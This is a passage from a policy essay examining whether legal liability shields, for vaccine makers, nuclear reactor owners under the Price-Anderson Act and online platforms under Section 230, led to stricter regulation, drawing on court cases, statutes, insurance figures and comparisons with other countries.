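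Other campaigners want to make the table longer. Lawyers who represent claimants asked Kennedy to add a list of injuries and threatened to sue if he refused. A petition to his department proposed hundreds of additions. In May 2026 a group of legal scholars objected that the petition's evidence, much of it from the leaflets packed with vaccines, did not show causation, and warned that many unjustified claims would delay the good ones. The programme has paid an average of more than $400,000 a family. At that average, another 10,000 successful claims would cost over $4 billion, about three-quarters of everything it paid in its first 36 years.

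Little of this had changed the law by late 2026. CSPI's *The Straight Shot* (2025) records that Kennedy promised in July 2025 to "fix" the compensation programme, but his department had not altered the table by May 2026. That summer it moved to end the emergency authorisations for Covid-19 products, but the PREP Act shield stayed in place, as the title of Kyrylenko's *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (2026) indicates. In October the department announced a package on vaccine injuries that included a research clinic and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected reactions, but did not change anybody's right to sue.

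Representative Paul Gosar of Arizona introduced a bill in July 2025 to end the manufacturers' protection. A rival bill from Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, would keep the protection and improve the compensation program by raising caps, adding special masters and allowing five years to file. Neither had become law by December 2026, and each will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

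State legislatures can't lift a federal shield, but they decide which vaccines schoolchildren must have. CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* shows how active they had been on vaccines by July 2026.

### Did the shield cause the distrust?

Campaigners say that protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits reduced public trust, or at least that repeal would restore it. If a company can't be taken to court over its product's design, a parent may reasonably wonder whether it is hiding something. Malone (2026), in *America's War on Medical Freedom*, compares vaccines with cattle feed and lawnmowers, where customers can sue the makers. Grey also thinks that removing lawsuits can reduce citizens' confidence in their government, though this is an argument rather than a measured effect.

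Britain, by comparison, never gave the makers of ordinary childhood vaccines such a shield. The share of British children vaccinated against pertussis fell from nearly 80 per cent in the early 1970s to about 30 per cent by 1978, after reports that the vaccine caused brain damage. In 1979 Parliament set up a payment scheme for severely injured people, who remained free to sue. A second scare, over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, still followed, beginning with a 1998 paper by the doctor Andrew Wakefield. Lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers had been paying him, so in this case the right to sue helped to create the distrust.

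France also lets people sue vaccine makers. In a 2016 survey of 67 countries by the Vaccine Confidence Project, a London research group, 41 per cent of French respondents disagreed that vaccines were safe, about three times the average.

The timing in the United States doesn't fit the campaigners' account well either. Parents angry about the pertussis vaccine were already suing before 1986, and their lawsuits led to the shield. In 2001, when the shield was well established, 94 per cent of Americans told Gallup that it was extremely or very important for parents to have their children vaccinated. That share was still 84 per cent in 2019, but was down to 69 per cent in 2024. The sharp fall came with the pandemic, when the PREP Act shield was in force, but so were vaccine mandates, and vaccination had become a partisan issue. By 2024 about nine in ten Democrats but only about half of Republicans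 still thought childhood vaccination that important, though both groups live under the same liability law.

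## Did the cap on nuclear liability lead to strict nuclear regulation?

Judged by timing, nuclear power fits the backlash claim better than railways, medicines or vaccines do. In September 1957, three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power station started up, Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident. Over the next 25 years, federal rules for reactors multiplied and utilities stopped ordering new reactors.

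The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the industry to private companies, required one federal permit to build a reactor and another to run it. The cap came in 1957, so it can't have caused this licensing requirement, though it may have made the later tightening of regulation more severe.

### Who pays after an accident

In the mid-1950s companies were reluctant to build reactors that they could not fully insure. A government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst possible accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, and insurers would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, made reactor owners buy that cover, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and limited the industry's total liability for one accident to the combined $560 million. Power companies and equipment suppliers had both told Congress they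 would probably stay out of the industry without a limit, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The act also protects suppliers, because the reactor's owner pays for an accident no matter who was at fault.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every large reactor must contribute afterwards. The limit was at first $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the pool and the private insurance together reached $560 million, and the government's promise to large reactors ended. The 2025 amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

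| Layer | Who pays | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 participating reactors | None | About $15 billion ($158 million per reactor) |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners | None | About $750 million |
| Government indemnity | Taxpayers | $500 million | None for large reactors |
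| Cap on liability | | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year into the pool, so the victims of a very large accident could wait almost seven years for the last of the money. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress has promised to consider further compensation but hasn't said where the money would come from.

The cap stayed at $560 million from 1957 to 1982 while prices rose, so in 2019 dollars it fell from about $5 billion to about $1.5 billion. The shield grew stronger in the same years that regulation grew stricter. Congress raised the cap to more than $7 billion in 1988 by increasing each reactor's maximum contribution to $63 million.

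Congress also made it easier for victims to win. Under a 1966 amendment, if the government declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies give up most of their legal defences. A victim then has to prove an injury or damage, its cost, and that the released radiation caused it, but not that anyone was careless. This amounts to strict liability. The NRC has never made such a declaration, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

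The act was supposed to last ten years. Congress has kept renewing it, most recently in March 2024, when a government spending bill, the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, extended it by 40 years to 31 December 2065. The NRC had recommended only ten more years, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), mainly because new kinds of reactor were on the way. Reactors licensed before the act expires keep their protection for as long as they run.

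### What the cap is worth, and whether it made owners careless

The cap saves a reactor owner the cost of insuring against damage above it. Estimates of that saving run from about $300,000 to $60 million per reactor per year.

In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) fitted a curve to what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the odds of a worst-case loss. They used the curve to price the cover that nobody was buying, and put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of between four and ten, which would put the later figure between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

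Government estimates of the subsidy vary just as much. The US Energy Information Administration put it at roughly $30 million in 1991 dollars, according to ThinkProgress' *How much of a subsidy is the Price-Anderson Nuclear Industry Indemnity Act?*. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, from 2008, puts it at about $600,000. According to the same report, a subsidy ten times as large would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by only 1 per cent. In 1975, Congress's auditors estimated it at $317,000 to $403,000 in 2001 dollars, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS.

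The estimates use different years' prices and different caps, but the larger problem is that there is almost no data. No American reactor accident has done enough public damage to exhaust the first layer of insurance. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) fits a statistical distribution to past accidents worldwide, but the distribution is so lopsided that the average loss is infinite unless the analyst assumes a maximum, and that maximum then largely determines the answer. Anthony Heyes, who had corrected the 1990 estimate, admitted in *Regulation* (2002), a Cato Institute magazine, that both calculations assumed somebody at the insurance company knew the true odds. "Of course, no such person exists," he wrote, and he thought the real subsidy might well be ten times his own figure.

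Heyes had little doubt that the cap weakens owners' incentive to prevent the very worst accidents, because their losses would be far below the $100 billion of damage such an accident could do. He argued that, with lawsuits weakened, the NRC has to stop owners from cutting corners. When plaintiffs challenged a similar cap in Canada in the 1990s, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the cap must make accidents more likely, but that nobody could say by how much.

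The effect is probably small, for two reasons. Even without a cap, the largest claims would have bankrupted the owner and gone partly unpaid. A reactor owner also has a great deal to lose on its own site. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, while insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the cap, noted in a 2011 report on nuclear subsidies that a proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland would have had about $6.5 billion of insurance for its owner's property and lost business, 14 times what the owner had to provide for the public. The group saw this as proof that insurers could cover the public better, but it also means that owners take accidents seriously for their own sake.

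### How the rules grew

Nuclear regulation first tightened in the same law that capped liability, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had approved a reactor near Detroit despite doubts among its own safety advisers. This infuriated Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the act's two namesakes, so the act also required a public hearing on every reactor application and made the advisers' reports public. Congress struck this bargain before any accident had angered the public. The hearings gave opponents a place to object to each new plant.

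The next big change came from environmental law, not from accidents. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was not obeying a new law that required it to weigh environmental harm, such as the effect of hot water on rivers and bays, before licensing any reactor. The agency stopped issuing licences for about a year and a half while it rewrote its procedures.

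In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC because critics did not trust an agency to regulate an industry it was also supposed to promote. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975. The cap and the AEC's double role both came from the wish to get the industry started, so critics of one probably disliked the other. But Congress renewed the cap in 1975, a year after it ended the double role.

Three Mile Island led to the most sudden tightening of regulation. The NRC paused licensing and then required better operator training, redesigned control rooms, emergency plans for the surrounding area and full-time inspectors at each plant. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the agency also began requiring owners to carry insurance for cleaning up their own sites, now at least $1.06 billion per reactor site.

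The Three Mile Island accident was a focusing event, but unpaid victims played no part in the regulatory response. Insurers were already advancing living expenses when the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and some evacuees sent back money they hadn't spent. The presidential commission that investigated blamed poor training, confusing equipment and complacency in the industry and the NRC. The cap might have encouraged the complacency, but the owner's loss of its reactor was much larger than any claim the cap could have blocked.

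### How much did regulation cost?

Reactor prices are a poor measure of the NRC's strictness, though its critics often use them, because other things raise prices too. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American construction costs were climbing steeply before Three Mile Island, and some of the plants still under construction in 1979 became extremely expensive. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in 2017 that the comparison left out interest, which is a large part of the bill when a project runs late, and that nobody independent had audited the Korean figures.

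*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants by component and attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. Some of the extra supervision may itself have been a response to regulation, so the study doesn't isolate the NRC's share of the increase. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, blames "activist regulation" for some of the overruns, but also blames subsidies that pushed companies to build ever larger plants in the 1960s. High costs are therefore weaker evidence of strict regulation than they seem, and they are not evidence that the liability cap led to it.

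### Did anyone demand strict rules because of the cap?

Opponents certainly used the cap as an argument. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two unfinished plants in the Carolinas asked the courts to strike it down. They won at first before a judge who thought the cap encouraged irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It found the limit a rational way to encourage private investment and pointed to Congress's promise to act if damages exceeded it. It also reasoned that the cap did not make licensing less rigorous and that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. The Court treated regulation as a substitute for lawsuits, much as Shavell's theory does, but that regulation already existed.

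In June 1976 Californians rejected, by about two to one, an initiative that would have blocked new nuclear plants and restricted existing ones unless the liability limit was lifted and the legislature was satisfied about safety and waste. Shortly before the vote, the legislature passed milder laws that stopped new plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. In 1978 Montana voters passed an initiative that required a statewide vote on any nuclear plant and forbade limits on the plant's liability. This is the closest link between the cap and a strict new rule, although Montana had no nuclear power plant to apply it to.

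The cap's critics in Washington mostly wanted to end it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a giveaway to a "mature, wealthy industry" when Congress renewed it in 2005, and Environment America made a similar complaint in 2024 in *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy*. This backlash against the shield has mainly led to a higher cap.

The shield may also have provoked less anger because it did not block ordinary lawsuits. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated in 1974 and died in a car crash that November. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out punitive damages under state law. Price-Anderson did not cover such plants at the time of the contamination,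 but the majority took its history as evidence that Congress expected victims to still be able to sue under state law.

Suing has become harder since then, partly because of regulation. Since 1988 federal courts have been able to take over any lawsuit about a nuclear accident. Arceneaux and colleagues report that most of these courts now judge a company's care by the federal limits on radiation doses, so a company that stays within those limits can usually defeat a claim. Existing rules have similarly protected makers of generic drugs and approved medical devices in court.

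### The same cap in other countries

If the cap led to strict regulation, other countries with caps should also have regulated strictly. Nuclear liability laws abroad have much in common with the American one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that they typically hold the operator alone liable, without proof of fault. France limited its operator's liability to about €91 million until 2016, a tiny fraction of the American figure. South Korea set a limit of 300 million special drawing rights, an international unit of account, worth several hundred million dollars.

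Neither France nor South Korea tightened nuclear regulation as the United States did in the 1970s. France quickly licensed dozens of reactors under a safety office inside the industry ministry, and did not create a fully independent regulator until 2006. South Korea created one in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Unlike the United States, both countries had centralised, state-controlled power companies and gave local opponents few ways to block a plant. These differences explain the pace of regulation far better than the liability limit, which was lower in both countries than in the United States.

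Some of the harshest reactions to nuclear power happened in countries with no liability cap. Japan has held reactor operators to unlimited liability since 1961. After Fukushima it set up a new regulator, imposed much stricter standards and kept nearly all its reactors shut for years. Germany abolished its cap in 1985 and closed its last reactors in 2023. In both countries, a frightening accident or long-standing opposition was enough to cause a backlash without a cap.

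### Did sharing the bill make the industry police itself?

The American pool gives every reactor owner a stake in the safety of all the others. At 2025 amounts, a company with 12 reactors could owe nearly $2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which recommends a similar scheme for AI developers, describes how closely the industry monitors itself. Insurers send engineers to inspect plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up, also inspects them, and companies must belong to it to join the mutual insurer that covers their own property. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the utility's two top executives.

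The pool probably didn't start the industry's self-policing. It had existed since 1975, but the industry founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. At that time an owner would have paid at most $5 million per reactor toward someone else's accident, which was tiny compared with the cost of a shutdown. Trout lists peer pressure, shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of regulation among the reasons self-policing worked. Government rules therefore helped to produce the private ones and were not replaced by them. Still, the pool weakens the idea that a shield necessarily makes companies indifferent to safety. Unlike the flat tax on vaccines, it can make an accident expensive for people who can prevent the next one.

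### Looser rules under the same cap

The federal government has recently tried to make reactors easier to license. In July 2024, less than four months after extending the cap, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for developers of new reactor designs and directed the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. He also gave the NRC until February 2026 to propose a wholesale revision of its rules and until that November to finish it. In a separate order, he told the Department of Energy to approve some test reactors without an NRC licence. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman.

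This is an unusual swing towards leniency, because American deregulation has mostly spared safety rules. It is also incomplete, since commercial reactors still need a licence under the 1954 act, which a president can't repeal. The NRC had eased its rules before, in 1989, when it created a single licence to build and run a reactor. The attacks of September 2001 and then Fukushima led it to add requirements again. The reasons given for the latest changes were the demand for electricity, including from data centres, and competition with China and Russia, not the liability cap.

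The cap stays in place until at least 2065, so stronger lawsuits won't make up for weaker licensing, as they would need to under Shavell's model. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978 partly because licensing was rigorous, and that reason is less convincing if the new rules are not rigorous.

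## Did immunity for online platforms produce the laws that now bind them?

People who warn of a backlash cite Section 230 more often than any other liability shield. Congress passed it in 1996, and platforms now face a growing number of laws, lawsuits and court orders. But the strictest general laws came from the European Union and Britain, where platforms had much weaker protection than in the United States. If a stronger shield leads to heavier regulation, the United States should have the strictest laws.

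### Two libel cases and an amendment

In 1991 a federal court dismissed a libel suit against CompuServe, an early online service, over a newsletter that it carried. The court treated CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookshop, because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the offending statements. Four years later a New York court reached the opposite conclusion about Prodigy, a rival service, after a user of one of its message boards accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud. Because Prodigy had guidelines for its users and removed posts that broke them, the court treated it as a publisher, responsible for whatever it left up.

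In the Cato Institute paper *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, Inserra (2026) explains the "moderator's dilemma" that resulted. A service that never looked at its users' posts was fairly safe from liability, while one that tried to keep out obscenity risked liability for everything it missed.

Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, responded with an amendment to the Communications Decency Act. Its first part stops courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Its second part protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. Congress passed this liability shield together with heavy regulation, mainly of online indecency. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of the regulation for violating the First Amendment, but the shield remained law.

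### Immunity even after a complaint

Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, somebody used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise merchandise that joked about the attack. The adverts listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, and he received many angry and threatening calls. AOL took adverts down when he complained, but new ones kept appearing, so Zeran sued AOL. Under the CompuServe ruling, a distributor could be liable once it knew about a harmful statement, and AOL knew about the adverts from Zeran's complaints.

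In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to hold an online service liable for messages it had been told about. The court thought that such liability, for a service with millions of users, might severely restrict what people could post. Other courts followed the ruling, and some later applied the immunity to recommendation algorithms and product design.

According to Carson, critics of Section 230 disagree about what went wrong. Some think Congress should have protected only the removal of objectionable posts and left courts to work out the rest. Others think the statute was sound until *Zeran* erased the difference between publishers and distributors. Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, calls the idea that Congress meant only to apply the old distributor rule online "a bogus meme". If Goldman is wrong, judges helped create the shield,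 as they did the railways' protection.

The immunity was broad. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on dating apps, and more than 1,400 men came to his home and workplace expecting sex. Several companies removed the profiles, but Grindr did not. Herrick claimed that Grindr's app was unsafely designed, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2019 because it would have held the company liable for the former boyfriend's posts.

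### What the shield never covered

Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions or copyright and trademark claims, and it doesn't protect a company's own content. In 2008 a federal appeals court allowed a housing discrimination claim against Roommates.com, which made users describe themselves by choosing from prepared answers. The same court later ruled that Yahoo could be liable for breaking a promise to remove posts about a woman who had relied on that promise. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), it allowed a claim brought after a fatal crash over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and seemed to reward fast driving.

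Some claims would have failed without the immunity. Relatives of people killed by the terrorist group ISIS argued that Twitter had helped the group by leaving its posts up. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that failing to remove enough of the posts was not aiding terrorism, so it did not need to interpret Section 230. Immunity made no difference to the outcome, though in other cases it saved companies the cost of litigating that far.

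### What the immunity did for companies and to victims

That saving is the best-documented benefit of Section 230. Inserra cites a 2019 report by Engine, a group that supports start-ups, which estimated that getting a case dismissed at the outset usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while a case that goes on to discovery and trial can cost hundreds of thousands. A large company can pay such bills, but a small forum may settle or close instead.

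Inserra also cites a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt. It found that 28 per cent of social media start-ups succeeded, against just under 8 per cent of digital music start-ups, which had weaker protection from copyright claims. But music companies also had to buy licences from record labels, so the study can't show how much of the gap was due to liability.

The critics also have some evidence from copyright. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, so a website that ignores a valid complaint about a pirated video risks having to pay damages. In 2007 YouTube introduced a system that automatically compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners. Herrick had no such system to help him, although he too could tell the company exactly what was wrong. Platforms seem to have taken more care where they could lose a lawsuit, which fits the first step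 of the backlash claim. They also took down lawful videos by mistake, as Inserra would expect.

Some victims went without compensation because courts dismissed their cases under the immunity. Carson told the Senate about families whose children had been preyed on by platform users or had harmed themselves, and who found that the law offered them no realistic remedy. It is harder to say whether platforms would have been much safer without the shield, because governments in Europe, where the immunity was weaker, complained of much the same harms from the same companies.

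### Congress removes part of the shield

Backpage was a classified advertising site whose adult section included adverts for trafficked children. Three young women who had been sold through the site sued Backpage, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 blocked their claims. The judges added that if the harm outweighed the law's benefits, the remedy was legislation. In January 2017 Senate investigators reported that Backpage had edited adverts to hide signs of illegality. In 2018 Congress passed a law known as FOSTA, which removed the immunity for certain claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website intending to promote prostitution.

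This law is the clearest federal reaction to Section 230. The victims had lost their cases because of the immunity, judges had told them to go to Congress, and Congress changed the rule that had defeated them. The law was mainly a backlash against the shield, but it came 22 years later.

FOSTA changed platforms' behaviour quickly. Craigslist closed its personal adverts two days after the bill passed the Senate. Inserra reports that other sites removed sex education and conversations in which sex workers warned each other about dangerous clients, and that some shut down. Prosecutors have hardly used the new powers. Congress's auditors found in 2021 that prosecutors had brought one case under the new crime, and that investigations had become harder as sites moved abroad. According to Inserra, nobody has won damages from a platform under the law.

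Defenders of Section 230 also argue that FOSTA was unnecessary. Federal agents seized Backpage days before the president signed it, and a jury later convicted former operators of the site under older laws. That is a fair point about prosecution, but it doesn't address the women's civil claims that the courts had dismissed.

Congress has not gone much further, although its members have proposed removing the immunity for posts about drugs, guns, health misinformation and much else, or repealing it altogether. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* suggests this is because Democrats mostly want platforms to remove more material, while Republicans accuse them of removing too much. Public anger also came late. In 2015, nearly two decades after the law passed, more than 70 per cent of each party's supporters still thought technology companies were good for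 the country. CSIS dates the change to the 2016 election and to later disputes over political bias and vaccine misinformation. The public did eventually become angry, as the backlash claim predicts, but much of that anger was about politics rather than uncompensated victims.

### Lawsuits that avoid the immunity

Courts have narrowed Section 230 more than Congress has. After the Snapchat ruling, lawyers shifted their complaints from what users posted to how platforms worked, including endless feeds, notifications and autoplay. In 2024 another federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who died imitating a "blackout challenge" in a video that TikTok had recommended. The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

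Some of these cases produced verdicts in 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies are appealing, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

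In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were. In August the judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention. The judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and required warnings, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that in October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state another $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. The state argued in that case that Meta had deceived its users, and Section 230 does not protect a company's own false statements.

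The immunity also became less useful to companies before trial. The judge overseeing about 2,400 addiction lawsuits had decided that Section 230 narrowed the claims but did not bar them entirely, and Meta wanted an appeals court to review that decision at once. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, refused on 10 August, because Section 230 is a defence against liability and not a right to avoid a lawsuit. A company in that position may now have to go through discovery and a trial before it can appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts have been weakening the law for three or four years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the ruling absurd and thinks it contradicts the statute's text. Trial judges can still dismiss weak cases early,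 though. Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, reports that in March a judge used Section 230 to dismiss, for now, a class action over scam investment adverts on Meta's platforms because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create the adverts.

Sixteen days after the appeals court ruled, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, during the second week of a trial in Oakland. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) gives the price as at least $12.1 billion over ten years, with another $5 billion if rival platforms adopt similar protections. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out what it agreed to change, subject to the court's approval:

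- Users under 18 get two hours a day by default, and none between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limit.
- Meta must stop sending them notifications overnight and during school hours.
- They cannot use filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and can choose a feed that isn't personalised.
- An independent auditor reports on whether Meta complies.

These rules would count as heavy regulation if a legislature had passed them, so in a sense Meta did end up with heavy rules after a long period of immunity. But the states got the rules by suing, which a stronger shield might have prevented. They also had claims that the shield had never covered. Platformer, a technology newsletter, thought the states had an especially strong case under a 1998 federal law on children's privacy.

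A supporter of the backlash claim could answer that decades of immunity let companies build products around compulsive use, which made the eventual correction bigger, and that earlier lawsuits might have led to safer designs at much lower cost. This is plausible but untestable. The lawyers who sued after 2021 also had internal documents and research on teenagers that would not have existed in 2006.

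### New rules from Congress and the states

The main new federal rule for platforms is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule. This is heavy regulation, though of a narrow kind of material. It also addresses a gap left by *Zeran*, under which a victim who told a platform about an image had no claim if the platform did nothing. Inserra objects that the act sets no penalty for false complaints, so platforms will remove lawful images to be safe.

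States have tried to do much more, especially for children. Several have passed laws requiring age checks or a parent's consent before a child can open an account, and others regulate feeds and notifications. Platforms have challenged many of them in court:

| Law | What it required | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Florida, 2021 | Limits on platforms' freedom to remove posts or users | The Supreme Court sent both cases back in 2024, but said that choosing what to show in a feed is protected speech |
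| Arkansas, 2023 | A parent's consent for children's accounts | A federal judge struck it down in March 2025 |
| California, 2024 | Limits on "addictive" feeds, and like counts hidden from children by default | An appeals court blocked the rule on like counts in 2025 but let most of the law stand |
| Mississippi, 2024 | Age checks and a parent's consent | The Supreme Court let the state enforce it in August 2025 while the challenge went on |

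*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes the results of such challenges as mixed and many cases as unfinished. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages, so the constitutional limits may be loosening where children are concerned.

Section 230 holds back state regulation because it overrides state laws that conflict with it. Carson complained that it had blocked states' efforts before anyone could test them. In this respect the shield led to lighter rules, the opposite of what the backlash claim predicts.

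### Weaker shields and stricter laws abroad

The European Union adopted its own protection for online services in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. A company that hosts users' posts is not liable for illegal ones so long as it doesn't know about them, and it must act quickly once it does. Governments may not order it to monitor everything its users post. Britain, then a member, put the same rules into its own law in 2002. Kenneth Zeran would have had a much better chance of winning under these rules, since his complaint would have ended AOL's protection unless it acted quickly.

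If the strength of the shield determined the strength of the reaction, Europe should have regulated platforms less than the United States. It has regulated them far more:

| | Protection for hosting users' posts | Main law on platforms | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Holds even after a complaint, with exceptions | No general federal law | Depends on the law |
| European Union | Lost if the host knows and fails to act | Digital Services Act, 2022 | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |
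| Britain | Lost if the host knows and fails to act | Online Safety Act, 2023 | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Australia | Limited, for hosts unaware of the material | Online Safety Act, 2021, with a minimum age of 16 since December 2025 | A$49.5 million for breaking the age rule |

The Digital Services Act makes every hosting company provide a way to report illegal material and explain its decisions to remove posts. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also study the risks they create, including risks to children, take steps to reduce them, and pay for yearly audits. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, the first fine under the act. The act added this heavy regulation but kept the old conditional immunity.

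Britain's Online Safety Act goes further in some ways. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces its duties to protect users from illegal material and children from some lawful material, such as posts that encourage eating disorders. Since July 2025, sites that carry pornography have had to check their users' ages.

Australia is even harder for the backlash claim to explain. In 2021 its highest court ruled that newspapers and broadcasters were legally the publishers of comments that readers left on their Facebook pages, a result that Section 230 would have prevented in the United States. Three years later Australia became the first country to ban children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. Denmark and Malaysia announced similar plans in late 2025.

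The comparison is imperfect because the threat of lawsuits in Europe may have been weak even where the law allowed them. Europeans rarely sue over such harms, since damages are usually lower and large group actions less common. Shavell's theory predicts more regulation wherever victims are unlikely to sue, with or without a formal shield. If that explains Europe's regulation, the cause is the whole legal system, and immunity for platforms is a small part of it.

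American immunity could also have affected other countries indirectly. Meta, Google and Twitter designed their products in California, grew rich under American law and then took the products abroad, so European legislators may have been reacting to companies that Section 230 helped to create. That probably explains part of the European legislation, but Europe still passed the new laws after two decades of applying its own liability rules to those companies. Many of the new duties, such as age checks and risk assessments, also cover problems that lawsuits over individual posts would never have reached.

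### The First Amendment as an explanation

The simplest explanation for the light American rules is that the courts would not allow heavier ones. Congress tried to restrict indecency online in 1996 but lost in court the next year. States have since passed many laws on platforms, so American legislators plainly wanted to regulate. European and British legislators must also respect free expression, but their courts let governments restrict harmful speech much more readily.

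The Meta settlement is good evidence for this explanation, because Meta agreed to rules that a state might not have been able to impose. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, points out that Meta promised to hide like counts from teenagers by default, which is almost exactly what the appeals court had stopped California from requiring. Kosseff sees the deal as a way for governments to get around the Constitution, since Meta had warned that losing could cost it up to $1.4 trillion and probably felt unable to refuse. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the deal as a fast route to protections that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require.

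The First Amendment also makes Section 230's effects harder to measure. Inserra argues that many people who blame the immunity for misinformation or hateful posts are really objecting to free speech law, since most such posts are legal and nobody could win a lawsuit over them anyway. If that is right, repeal would change less than either side expects. It would matter most in cases like those of Herrick and the women who sued Backpage, where the harm was serious, the conduct was illegal and the platform had a chance to stop it.

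## Which shields brought no backlash, and which technologies were regulated without one?

People remember the famous liability shields because something dramatic followed. They rarely write about shields that caused no trouble, so the famous cases make backlash look more common than it is. A list of shields compiled for another purpose would give a fairer sample.

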